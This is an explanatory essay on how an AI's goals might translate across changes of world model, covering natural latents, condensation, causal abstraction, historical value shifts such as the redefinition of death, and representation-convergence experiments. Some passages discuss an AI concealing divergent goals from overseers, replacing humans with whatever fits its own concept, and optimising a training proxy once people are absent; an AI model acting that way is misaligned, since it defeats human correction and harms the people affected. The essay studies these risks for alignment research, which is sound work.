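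By the theorem, the second agent's latent variable determines the first agent's if the first is natural and the second also satisfies mediation. Suppose a rival theory of gases explains everything the two chunks have in common, but one of its states leaves open whether the temperature is 20 or 25 degrees. By mediation, the chunks vary independently within that state, so one would sometimes be at 20 degrees while the other was at 25. But by redundancy the two chunks always give the same temperature, and the rival theory makes the same predictions. Its states must therefore fix the temperature, even if its inventors had no concept of temperature.

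This applies directly to goals, although Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss goal translation. Suppose an agent's old goal scores temperatures. Each state of the new theory has exactly one temperature, so the agent can give the state that temperature's score. Whatever the new theory calls its states, the agent can calculate the temperature by using the theory to predict the state of one chunk and then measuring the predicted chunk in the old way.

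If two latent variables are both natural over the same observables, each is a function of the other. They therefore carry the same information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do, so the agent does not have to choose between them.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the result survives small errors in mediation and redundancy. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. By a standard result in information theory, their best guess is therefore wrong at most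 6 per cent of the time.

That figure is an average, and nearly all the errors concern coins that are almost fair. An agent with a goal about majorities could rely on the translation for most coins but might go badly wrong if it had a reason to manufacture fair ones.

### A formal counterpart of incommensurability

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If a latent variable satisfies mediation but is not natural, there is no guarantee that every rival model determines it. The proof uses two extreme rival models, one with X₁ itself as its latent variable and the other with X₂. Both satisfy mediation trivially, since someone who knows everything about one chunk of gas cannot learn more about it from the other. A latent variable that both models determine must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

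For example, suppose an agent's old concept combines the temperature of the gas with the position of one molecule in the first chunk. A rival model whose latent variable was the state of the second chunk would account for everything the chunks have in common. That variable would determine the temperature but not the molecule's position.

The converse holds only if we assume mediation from the start. As a reader of the online version of *Natural Latents* pointed out, a constant such as the number 7 is trivially a function of every model's latent variables but explains nothing.

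Under this half of the theorem, for any concept that explains what the observables have in common but is not natural, some possible theory makes the same predictions and has no equivalent concept. This can be read as a formal counterpart of incommensurability, though Wentworth and Lorell mention Quine's indeterminacy and not Kuhn or Feyerabend.

The other half counts against the strong thesis. Where a natural latent exists, every rival model that makes the same predictions and explains the connection between the observables contains an equivalent latent, however different the rest of its vocabulary is. Temperature was one of Feyerabend's own examples of a term without an exact counterpart. The theorem matches the latents' values, which is enough for scoring plans, though Feyerabend could reply that it doesn't match their meanings.

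The theorem supports pessimism less than it may seem to. The rival theories in the proof simply repeat the data from one chunk without summarising it, so a scientist would not take them seriously. A concept may also survive in a new theory without being guaranteed to. For example, the position of a molecule is not redundant across two chunks of gas, but a new theory of gases might well still include it. An agent whose goal uses such a concept should check whether the theory it has adopted includes the concept before concluding that the goal cannot be translated.

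### Models that only nearly agree

The theorem assumes that the two models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. People usually replace a theory because it made a wrong prediction, so an agent can apply the theorem only to observables in the shared domain.

This limits what the theorem can settle. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two weighings of the same slow container, so they have the container's mass in common. At low speed, Einstein's theory determines Newton's mass, but both rest mass and relativistic mass match it. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either for a container moving at 0.6c, because the two theories differ at that speed.

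Even in the domain they share, two theories rarely make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), one of the posts that led to *Natural Latents*, shows that the theories' natural latents need not be close, however small the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions.

The post describes two agents with different beliefs about a channel that carries a million-bit message. The first is almost certain that the channel works, so that the output X₂ is a copy of the input X₁. The second is almost certain that the channel is broken and that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions therefore diverge by only about 50 bits, so evidence as strong as 50 heads in a row from a coin that might be two-headed would be enough to convert either agent to the other's view. But the natural latent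 is the whole million-bit message for the first agent and empty for the second.

This may not be a defect in the theory. In the discussion of the post, one reader argued that the two agents have very different beliefs about the world, and that a short scientific paper can rightly change how its readers divide up a subject. The same applies to goals. If an agent wants to protect the message that the two ends share, and then discovers that they share nothing, there is nothing left for it to protect, just as there was no phlogiston to remove. A good theory of translation would not automatically supply a substitute goal.

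The example does show that an agent can't infer from a modest divergence that its old concepts have survived. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove something similar about a class of models that includes many language models and image classifiers. A model of this kind turns each input and each possible output into a list of numbers, and uses the two lists to calculate the output's probability. If two models give exactly the same probabilities, and their lists are varied enough, a linear transformation converts one model's lists into the other's. But if the probabilities diverge, however slightly, the lists can be entirely dissimilar.

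Their proof takes one model, rearranges which outputs lie near each other, and then makes both the original and the rearranged model more and more confident. Both end up giving nearly all the probability to the same answer, so their predictions converge while their internal arrangements stay different. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter measure, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that models close by that measure have similar lists. Closeness by this measure therefore preserves concepts, but it requires the models' predictions to agree on improbable outcomes as well as likely ones.

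Wentworth and Lorell have themselves suggested a few possible remedies. Their post on tiny mixtures suggests using a different measure of closeness, or accepting only natural latents that survive small updates. It constructs latents for the two agents that still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within roughly 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. When the post appeared, it was not known whether this works beyond that one example. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, they say that another version of the theory, based on Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis), does tolerate approximate agreement.

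### Worlds with no natural latent

Sometimes two observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be computed from either observable and the observables are independent given that quantity. Two chunks of air in a room at equilibrium come close to meeting these conditions, but not if a heater is running at one end of the room. A chunk near the heater and one near the window then have different temperatures, so we can't infer a shared temperature from either alone. The agent in de Blanc's temperature example could create this situation by switching on the heater. The designers would then have to decide whether they wanted the average temperature, the temperature near the cot, or something else.

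Researchers have tried to relax the requirement that each observable determine the latent variable. A *stochastic natural latent* requires instead that once we know either observable, the other adds no information about the latent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, posted in August 2025, claimed that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. This would be useful because stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to detect in data. But Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes examples in which the error in one step grows without limit.

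A year later, *Redux* (Lorell, 2026) announced a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked by computer. It shows that the error of the original kind of latent is at most 1,771 times the error of the weaker kind, and contributors soon reduced this factor to 96. Even then, an error of 0.1 bits could become 9.6 bits, more information than most everyday temperature readings contain. Lorell's tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2, which would make the result much more useful in practice.

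Another approach uses many latent variables instead of a single one that explains everything. In Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, each latent variable helps to explain a particular group of observables. For each group, the theory compares the information in the latent variables that contribute to it with the information in the group itself. The best models have as little excess information as possible for every group at once.

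*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives the example of data points that fall into four clusters, arranged in two pairs. A good model has a variable for the centre of each cluster and another for the centre of each pair, and a single point is enough to estimate both fairly well. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of a theorem about condensation. If two models have no excess, each latent variable in one is a function of the corresponding variable in the other together with the variables above it. A goal about the centre of one cluster would therefore have a definite translation, but the translation might also have to mention the centre of that cluster's pair.

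For some parts of the world, two models may correspond even less closely. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers a random walk, in which a particle repeatedly steps left or right at random. One model might summarise the walk by the particle's position at noon, then at six in the morning and six in the evening, and so on into smaller intervals. Another could use eleven, five and seven. Both models are reasonable, but no variable in one corresponds exactly to a variable in the other. Eisenstat expects that a small number of variables in one model will nearly determine each variable in the other, and asks whether a closer correspondence is possible.

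This resembles Kuhn's later view, on which terms resist translation one by one but someone who knows a whole cluster of them can still say what they applied to. An agent that wanted the particle near the centre at noon could approximate that goal in the second model by controlling the particle's position at a few neighbouring times. The goal would lose some precision, but the agent would not have to choose a replacement at random.

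### A mapping can exist and be hard to find

Where Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies, it guarantees that the old concept is a function of the new model's latent variables, but that function may be extremely complicated. If a model stored the temperature only in encrypted form, the encrypted number would still determine the temperature, but nobody without the key could read it. The agent can avoid this difficulty if it can use the new model to predict a measurement, as in the example of the gas, but engineers who want to find the concept inside the model may still face it.

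Searching for a mapping that works is not enough to solve the problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies *causal abstraction*, a method for showing that a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables under which changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. This requirement is similar to de Blanc's.

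Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions every algorithm maps perfectly onto every network that solves the same task. The most important assumption is that no layer of the network loses any information about its input. In experiments, they found near-perfect mappings even for language models with random weights, which had not learned anything.

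An agent in an ontological crisis could face the same problem. If its new model keeps a complete record of its sensor data, a sufficiently elaborate mapping can apply the old theory to that record and assign an amount of phlogiston to every state of the new model. This would be a translation in form only, since the mapping would contain the whole old theory and the new model would supply only data. De Blanc's requirement that each model simulate the other gives some protection, because nobody could reconstruct the complete record from the amount of phlogiston.

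Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data or that it would work for new inputs. They describe such a mapping as an extreme form of overfitting. So one sensible test is whether a mapping chosen using some situations also fits others.

Another response is to accept only simple mappings, but researchers disagree about which mappings count as simple. Most allow linear mappings, which multiply the network's internal values by fixed numbers and add the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists find linear mappings too permissive, while others think they may be unnecessarily restrictive. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy without an assumption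 about how networks encode information. This gives the pessimist a narrower argument than the one from meaning, namely that the structure of two models may favour one mapping over another only once someone has decided what kinds of mapping to consider.

The agent also has to know which natural latent its goal is about. For example, the air in a nursery, the bathwater and the child each have a temperature, and the goal may concern only one of them. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have the hard task of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. They find it somewhat encouraging that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, since babies must then have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it.

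The theorem cannot help with a goal about something the observables don't determine. One participant in the discussion of *Natural Latents* thinks this is the main remaining challenge, because people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. For example, either of two thermometers on opposite sides of a nursery is enough to determine the air temperature, but even both together won't show whether the child is happy.

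## Whether concepts of value survive theory change as well as concepts of physics

The evidence for continuity so far comes mostly from physics and chemistry, where "mass", "temperature" and "dephlogisticated air" all have recognisable successors. But people who build an AI will mostly want it to care about things like happiness, fairness and comfort. Even if an agent could carry any goal about temperature into a new theory, it might have more trouble carrying over its concepts of value.

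### Better predictions, worse guidance

Scientists expect a new theory to reproduce the successful predictions of the theory it replaces. They would have rejected Einstein's theory of gravity if it had predicted Jupiter's position wrongly. No similar requirement protects evaluations when an agent changes its world model. The agent chooses between models by how well they predict its observations, so a model that ignores the difference between a good outcome and a bad one scores no worse unless that difference also helps to predict something.

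Suppose a museum's agent has to keep an original painting in the vault and a perfect copy on the wall. Its old model labels one canvas "original". Its new model describes only paint, varnish and cloth, and predicts much more accurately how both canvases will fade. Because the canvases are physically alike, the new model has a single state where the old one had two, "original in the vault" and "copy in the vault". A mapping from the new state to the old ones can at best give each a probability of one half. The agent then has no reason to stop someone swapping the canvases, so the curators would prefer the old model despite its less accurate predictions.

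New theories more often add detail than remove it. A model that tracked every atom since the seventeenth century would still determine which canvas the painter had touched. But "the original" might then correspond to an extremely complicated condition on atoms, and an agent interested only in prediction would have no reason to pick out that condition. A goal about the original would still have a correct translation, but the agent might never find it.

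Yudkowsky's comparison between rescuing values and accounting for old observations is therefore limited, because an agent that has mistranslated its goal may pursue the wrong thing even while all its predictions come true. An astronomer whose theory predicts no sunrise, by contrast, learns the next morning that the theory is wrong.

Concepts of physics do survive theory change better than concepts of value, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. A new theory has to keep the old theory's predictions but can drop its concepts, as chemists dropped phlogiston. Concepts of physics tend to survive because people adopted them for their predictive power, and some concepts of value have predictive power too. For example, a theory of human behaviour would predict poorly if it didn't distinguish hungry people from full ones. The concept of an original painting is less secure, since it predicts little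 except how much people will pay for a painting and how long they will queue to see it.

### Plans that leave the shared domain

A mistranslation may do no harm while the agent stays in familiar conditions, where the candidate translations agree. But a powerful agent with a goal such as "make people as happy as possible" looks for the plan with the highest score, and that plan may well lead to unfamiliar conditions.

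A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. An agent has 1,000 plans and two candidate translations of its goal. For the 990 plans that keep to familiar conditions, both translations give the same scores, which range from 0 to 10, and the best plan gets 10. The other ten plans lead to unfamiliar conditions, where each translation's score for a plan is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100 and is independent of the other translation's score.

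If the agent uses the first translation, the probability that at least one unfamiliar plan beats all the familiar ones is 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7 per cent, so it almost always chooses an unfamiliar plan, although only one plan in a hundred is unfamiliar. The winning plan scores about 82 on average by the first translation but 0 by the second, which is worse than the best familiar plan. If the agent becomes more powerful and can choose from 100 unfamiliar plans, the winning plan's average score rises to about 98 by the first translation and stays at 0 by the second, so if the second translation was the right one, the agent has become more confident without doing any better.

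The result depends on the assumption that the two translations are unrelated in unfamiliar conditions. If they never differed by more than 20 points, a plan that scored 82 on one would score at least 62 on the other, and either translation would be good enough. Translations that reflect the same purpose will often stay close, but not always, as the two ways of counting pleasure over time showed.

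The argument also applies less to goals that an agent can fully achieve in familiar conditions. An agent that has to keep a nursery at 20 degrees gains nothing by making it hotter, though it might still take extreme steps to make sure the temperature stays there.

Physicists also have to extend their concepts beyond familiar conditions, but they can do experiments there. They have found that unstable particles decay more slowly when moving at nearly the speed of light, as relativity predicts. No experiment could show whether a mind made by merging a thousand people should have one vote or a thousand. The only evidence would be what people think about it, and they may not have formed a view.

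### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Even people who take the danger of AI seriously disagree about how far human concepts of value carry over into an AI's ontology. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In one entry he claimed that an AI does not build its thoughts from our concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought this was very likely true even of GPT-3, an early large language model, and that little of what went on inside it would translate into human thinking.

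Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, suggests that this belief accounts for most of the differences between his expectations and Yudkowsky's. His own best guess is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the structure of the world leads very different minds to share certain concepts. His theorem with Lorell about natural latents is an attempt to specify when this must happen. He then works out what would follow if the hypothesis failed so badly that an AI could not contain any faithful translation of human concepts.

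In that case, nobody could give the AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions as people mean them. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would be using its own concept of "human", and would be willing to replace us with anything that fit that concept and was easier to maintain. Researchers who looked inside the AI would find at best weak correlations with human concepts, and these would break down in new situations. The AI would also be clever enough to notice that its goals were bound to diverge from ours, so it would have a reason to hide them. Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world.

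He admits that complete untranslatability is a simplification. In a world like this, he expects a faithful translation to exist but to be very long, so designers would need great precision to give it to the AI. He offers no figures, but as a rough illustration, a translation that takes 1,000 bits in the AI's internal language would be one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ expressions of that length. Each yes-or-no judgement about an example can at best halve the number of candidates, so designers with no other way to narrow them down would need at least 1,000 perfectly chosen examples. They would probably need far more, because candidates that have passed every test so far will tend to agree about the next ordinary example too.

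Wentworth thinks there is a roughly 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point. This is only a personal estimate, but even a one-in-ten chance of such an outcome would be serious.

Yudkowsky took a more moderate position in the discussion under the post than in his list. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world that any good predictor has to deal with. He expects less overlap on concepts to do with actions, since an AI can do different things from us. He expects the least overlap on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals.

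Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". People tend to treat ease as a property of the thing being understood, but it depends on how hard their brains have to work. An AI might have nothing like effort or a general notion of ease, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky still would not be very surprised to find a mapping for this concept, because it is fairly general. He is more worried about human values and about *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, which he regards as heavily reflective.

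Other participants tried to say which concepts are reflective in this sense. One listed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Martin Randall doubted that "marriage" belonged with the others, because a Catholic priest and a civil lawyer can disagree about whether two people were ever married, depending on which traditions each gives weight to. Another reply pointed out that people care a great deal about states such as pain and delight, and about having some control over their own futures. A robot that only wants to minimise the amount of blue in the universe needs to think about itself only if its own body is partly blue.

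The claim in Yudkowsky's list resembles what is called strong incommensurability between scientific theories, and his reply is closer to the weak version. Weak incommensurability would usually do less damage to goals, but here it could do nearly as much as the strong version, because the cluster of concepts that resists translation contains those people use to state what they ultimately want.

It is unclear whether Yudkowsky changed his mind between the two statements. Randall noticed the contrast and thought it might be an update, but added that Yudkowsky had not said so and had himself called the list a rant. Wentworth's later theorem with Lorell comes with no estimate of how many human values it covers, so we can't tell from it whether he would still say 10 to 20 per cent.

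Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement concerned a separate problem, which is whether present training methods can reliably aim an AI at what its builders intend. He doubts they can, even if a reasonably short mapping exists. Wentworth answered that he doubts it too, and that his hopes do not depend on these methods working. The natural abstraction hypothesis would help with finding a translation, but not with getting an AI to act on it.

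### Whether predicting people requires their concepts

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky starts from his own account of reflective concepts. If human values depend on what goes on inside humans, so does human behaviour, and to predict people, an AI has to model what goes on inside them. Lucius Bushnaq defended this view in the discussion of Wentworth's post. He argued that people behave enough like agents with goals that treating them as such is an efficient way to predict them, so an AI would probably represent their goals fairly explicitly. Similarly, dog owners can tell which food a dog will like, although "tasty to dogs" depends on the dog's tongue and brain rather than the owner's.

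This reply weakens the asymmetry between prediction and evaluation. People's judgements about what is good are events in the world, so a theory that covers people has to predict them. A model that could not distinguish the original painting from the copy would fail to predict what the curators did when they discovered a swap.

One objection was that people's behaviour often reveals different preferences from the values they profess, so a model of their behaviour might not include those values. Bushnaq answered that professed values also help with prediction, because people use them to understand themselves and act partly on that understanding. He compared this to predicting the mistakes students will make in a mathematics exam, which is much easier for someone who knows the correct answers. Similarly, an AI that hears people struggling to say what they value will predict their next words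 better if it has worked out what they are trying to say.

Wentworth, who was defending Yudkowsky's side for the sake of argument, offered the counterexample of an AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass exams and hold conversations by calculating which sounds from its speaker would lead to which results, without using any human concepts. Its model would contain the fields that make up people, but "person" would not be one of its concepts. Anyone who wanted to give it a human goal would have to specify the goal in terms of quantum fields.

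A reader asked why this would matter if the AI could always predict how people would answer questions like "Does this count as a company?" or "Would you accept this?" Another participant replied that it would matter when there was nobody to ask. During training, the AI has to match a real person's answers, and it could do this by tracking many different things, such as the sound waves in one part of the room or the contents of a computer's memory. These all coincide while the person is present. Once the person is gone, the AI may keep optimising for whatever it was tracking, which may not be something the person would have approved of.

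Everyone in the exchange accepted that no computer could simulate the world this way, which weakens the example. A real AI has to summarise, and Bushnaq argues that human goals are a good summary of human behaviour. David Jilk argued, in line with Davidson's reasoning, that an AI with a wholly incommensurable ontology could not learn from our books and would have to rebuild science through its own experiments, which might take decades. But even an AI that shares many human concepts only needs to summarise how people behave in the conditions it has to predict, and that summary may be a poor guide to what they would want in very different conditions.

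Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, asked whether Yudkowsky's argument also applies between two humans. One person's concept of "helpful" depends on that person's brain, so it must differ slightly from everyone else's. If the difference between people is tolerable but the difference between people and AIs might not be, the argument needs a threshold for how much difference is tolerable. Nobody in the discussion proposed one. The model of optimisation outside the shared domain suggests that no fixed threshold exists, because the same small difference between two concepts can matter more as an agent gains options.

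None of this shows that an AI able to represent human values would care about them. Bushnaq saw little reason to expect that by default. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is somewhat more hopeful. It grants that a system can know what honesty is without being moved by it, but argues that current AIs have to understand such concepts very early, which makes the concepts more likely to shape what the AIs want. Natural selection could not make use of an existing concept of genetic fitness, so it could not direct human motives at fitness itself.

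### Families without ancestors and believers without God

People have had to carry their values through many changes of belief, so human history offers some evidence about what can survive. However, *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on this subject usually choose examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis, so harder cases may be missing.

In an online discussion, one contributor imagined people who justify almost everything they value by saying it makes their ancestors happy, and who then learn that their ancestors are no longer around to be happy or sad. The contributor listed four responses that real people might find tempting. To see how they differ, suppose a family values honesty for its own sake, but looks after elderly parents and leaves food at graves for the ancestors' sake.

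| Response | Honesty | Care for elderly parents | Food at graves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up whatever depended on the ancestors | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Keep everything, but without the old justification | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Honour the ancestors as an idea | Keep | Keep | Keep, as a gesture |
| Keep most things, but correct what the belief had distorted | Keep | Keep | Probably drop |

Honesty survives in every row because it never depended on the belief. The second and third responses lead to the same daily life, but they would differ over a new question, such as whether to sell the family farm to pay for a child's operation. A family that honoured its ancestors as an idea would ask what they would have wanted, while a family that had only kept its old habits would have no such guidance.

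The fourth response is the best supported. Most people would want their parents fed and comfortable whether or not any ancestor approved, so the belief was only a convenient justification for something they already cared about. Leaving food at the graves made sense mainly because someone was supposed to enjoy it. This is close to what Yudkowsky calls rewinding. An agent that had only the theory would probably give the first response.

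The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that losing faith in God, LessWrong's example of an ontological crisis in humans, is much of a crisis. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012), he argues that a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter is not very different from the same world without the gods, and that both are very different from a world of particles. On this view, most of a former believer's concepts do not change.

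A reader objected that someone who derived every duty from God's will, and then lost their faith, would be left with no duties at all. Dai doubted that anyone lives like that. He thought God's approval is one consideration among many even for believers, so those who lose their faith can fall back on the others. This is probably true of most people, and it explains why loss of faith so seldom makes a kind person cruel. It also means we can learn little from the example about an agent with only one goal.

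### Keeping some values and dropping others

Dai thinks humans face a more serious crisis that they have not yet confronted. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and whose model of the world consists of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, which the new model doesn't provide.

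Our own values are about everyday objects too. Dai argues that the models we use day to day treat people as basic items, and the amount of pain someone feels as something like a label attached to that person. Physics contains no such labels. People still function after learning physics because they never really replaced the old model. They kept it, left their values unchanged, and learned to use physics for particular calculations. Dai calls this "rather clever" because nobody then has to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain.

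He doubts that it can work forever. People may one day exist in huge numbers of copies, or merge into group minds without clear boundaries, and then we won't be able to tell from the old model who is who. He also raises the possibility that no principled translation exists, because evolution put our world models together piecemeal. One reader replied that the problem looked underdetermined rather than impossible. If we require only that the robot still collect change in its original surroundings, many translations qualify, and we could add several more requirements before none did.

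Both could be right, because there may be many translations and no good reason to choose one of them. But our world models being a patchwork doesn't show that there are no such reasons. The purposes of the robot's owner are probably a patchwork too, and they would still rule out collecting the buttons.

In practice people often deal with one value at a time, and Dai (2012), in *Beware Selective Nihilism*, warns against doing this carelessly. He criticizes Yudkowsky's argument about *physical continuity*, the value that makes people reluctant to step into a teleporter that destroys them and builds a copy elsewhere. According to quantum physics, particles of the same type have no individual identity, so it makes no sense to ask whether the copy contains "the same atoms". As Dai reads him, Yudkowsky concluded that we should stop caring about physical continuity. But pain and happiness don't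 appear in fundamental physics either, so anyone who stops caring about physical continuity for that reason should stop caring about them too.

Yudkowsky answered that he still cared about continuity, but now looked for it in patterns or chains of cause and effect instead of in particles. Another reader, Tyrrell McAllister, defended the distinction differently. He argued that what matters is whether something reduces to things in fundamental physics, not whether it appears there itself. Pain might turn out to be a complicated arrangement of particles, whereas some talk of physical continuity corresponds to nothing.

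McAllister's test is the right one, because it separates things that have parts from things that don't exist. It also supports Dai's complaint that Yudkowsky showed that one account of physical continuity fails but didn't show that no other account works. People agree very well about which of today's chairs they sat on yesterday, so they must be relying on something. Dai recommends keeping all our apparent values until we understand ontological crises better, because someone who wrongly drops a value and lives without it for long enough may never recover it. An agent could follow the same rule, though it would sometimes protect things that turn out not to matter.

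*Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* raises a more general form of the worry that many values won't survive. It suggests that human values grew out of rough rules for satisfying innate drives, and that rough rules tend not to survive when people understand them better. Its first example is a person who disapproves of betting and then learns decision theory, in which every action with an uncertain result is a kind of bet. The disapproval is then hard to maintain, because even getting out of bed counts as betting.

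One reader replied, reasonably, that getting out of bed isn't betting. Decision theorists have widened the meaning of "bet", but anyone who wants to avoid casinos can still tell them from grocery shops. An agent that dropped its objection to gambling because of the wider meaning would be responding only to a change in how the word is used.

Happiness is a harder example. If happiness is the brain's signal that things have gone better than expected, keeping people permanently happy might require keeping their expectations permanently wrong. The same reader objected that favourite songs bring happiness without any surprise, which is evidence against the theory but not against the existence of happiness. Another said that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is a legitimate part of useful models of people, and didn't want anyone to interpret human preferences using a model that left it out.

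That last demand is a partial reply to the argument from asymmetry. No observation forces a new theory to preserve our evaluations, but people can refuse to let an AI judge outcomes with a theory that doesn't preserve them. They can enforce this only if they know what the AI's theory has left out.

In a further reply, Thane Ruthenis argued that real values always survive such changes. On this view, a child who looks forward to a cake and finds that nobody has baked it doesn't stop valuing cake, and a believer who learns that there is no God has only discovered that the world contains less of what they valued. Ruthenis even suggested defining values by this robustness. But that would make the claim true by definition, and wouldn't help an agent whose goal was not robust. It would also count a value as surviving even if it no longer guided any choice, as happens when someone who wanted only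 to please God learns that there is no God.

### How doctors and lawmakers redefined death

The history of the definition of death is more useful than these imagined cases, because real institutions had to make a choice and give their reasons. In the past, a person whose heart stopped also stopped breathing and lost all brain function within minutes, so nobody needed to decide which of these was death. Mechanical ventilators, which spread through hospitals from the 1950s, made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating for days after the brain had stopped working. Doctors now faced cases in which the old signs of death disagreed, even though ventilators had not overturned any theory of biology.

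In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a permanently non-functioning brain as a new criterion for death. The committee argued that keeping such patients on ventilators burdened families, hospitals, and other patients who needed the beds. It also argued that outdated criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. A surgeon in South Africa had performed the first human heart transplant less than a year earlier.

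In 1981 American lawyers and doctors agreed on a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which most states adopted in some form. Under the act, a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. A presidential commission that supported the act gave a different kind of reason from Harvard's. It argued that the brain coordinates the other organs, so once the brain stops working, there are still living parts but no longer a living organism.

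The lawmakers kept much of the old concept of death. In ordinary cases doctors could still declare death when the heart and lungs had stopped, and death still led to burial, inheritance and the end of treatment. Lawmakers only had to decide whether to count patients as dead when their hearts were beating but their brains were not working. The commission's reason was the better basis for a translation because it concerned what people had meant by death all along, while Harvard's reasons mostly concerned the interests of others. Freeing a hospital bed is good, but it has no bearing on whether the patient in it is alive. An agent translating a goal could make the same mistake by preferring whichever translation made its other tasks easier.

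The choice has since come into dispute. Some patients who meet the usual medical tests for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control hormones, so they have not lost "all functions of the entire brain" as the act requires. Lawyers and doctors also disagree about whether the loss must be irreversible, meaning nobody could undo it, or only permanent, meaning nobody will. A committee began work on a revised act in 2021 and paused in 2023 because its members could not agree.

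New Jersey makes an exception for people whose religion rejects the brain criterion for death. In 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until 2018, though she remained legally dead in California.

The choice between criteria of death is less arbitrary than it looks, because each side in the dispute has reasons that go back to why death matters. Those reasons have narrowed the choice to a few criteria, but not to one. The law could tolerate this because few patients were affected, families could object, and legislators had thirteen years between the Harvard report and the model act. An agent with orders to keep a patient alive would have had to decide whether the patient was still alive the first time a ventilator kept a heart beating after the brain had stopped working.

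## What experiments show about shared concepts between humans and AI systems

Wentworth and Yudkowsky's disagreement about alien concepts is partly testable. If the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts, AI systems trained separately on different kinds of data should sort things in similar ways. Several teams have tested this since 2024, mostly by comparing AI systems with each other. The results therefore involve people mainly through the captions and labels they wrote.

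### Comparing neighbours

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whatever their training task and whether they learn from text, images or sound. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's view that the objects we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes from that input, and inputs the network treats as alike get similar lists. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and nothing shows which numbers correspond. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network represents as similar. Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, they gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For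 each image they found the ten nearest images in the vision model's representation, and for its caption the ten nearest captions in the language model's. They then measured the average share of these neighbours that the two models had in common, which tended to be higher for more capable language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. This means the two models share, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten. Two random lists would share about 0.1 neighbours on average, so the agreement is above chance, but most of the neighbours differ.

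### Scores that rise with size

Some measures compare all the similarities between inputs at once, whether the inputs are near or far apart. The most common is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA, and later work questioned even that trend.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which bigger networks can score higher on measures of similarity without being more alike. Networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers get a higher CKA score by chance, even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 32-layer one produces 384 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by chance.

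Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, repeat the whole calculation many times, and find the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed. A real score counts only to the extent that it beats this threshold:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

For example, if the true pairing scores 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is about 0.14. A score below the threshold becomes zero.

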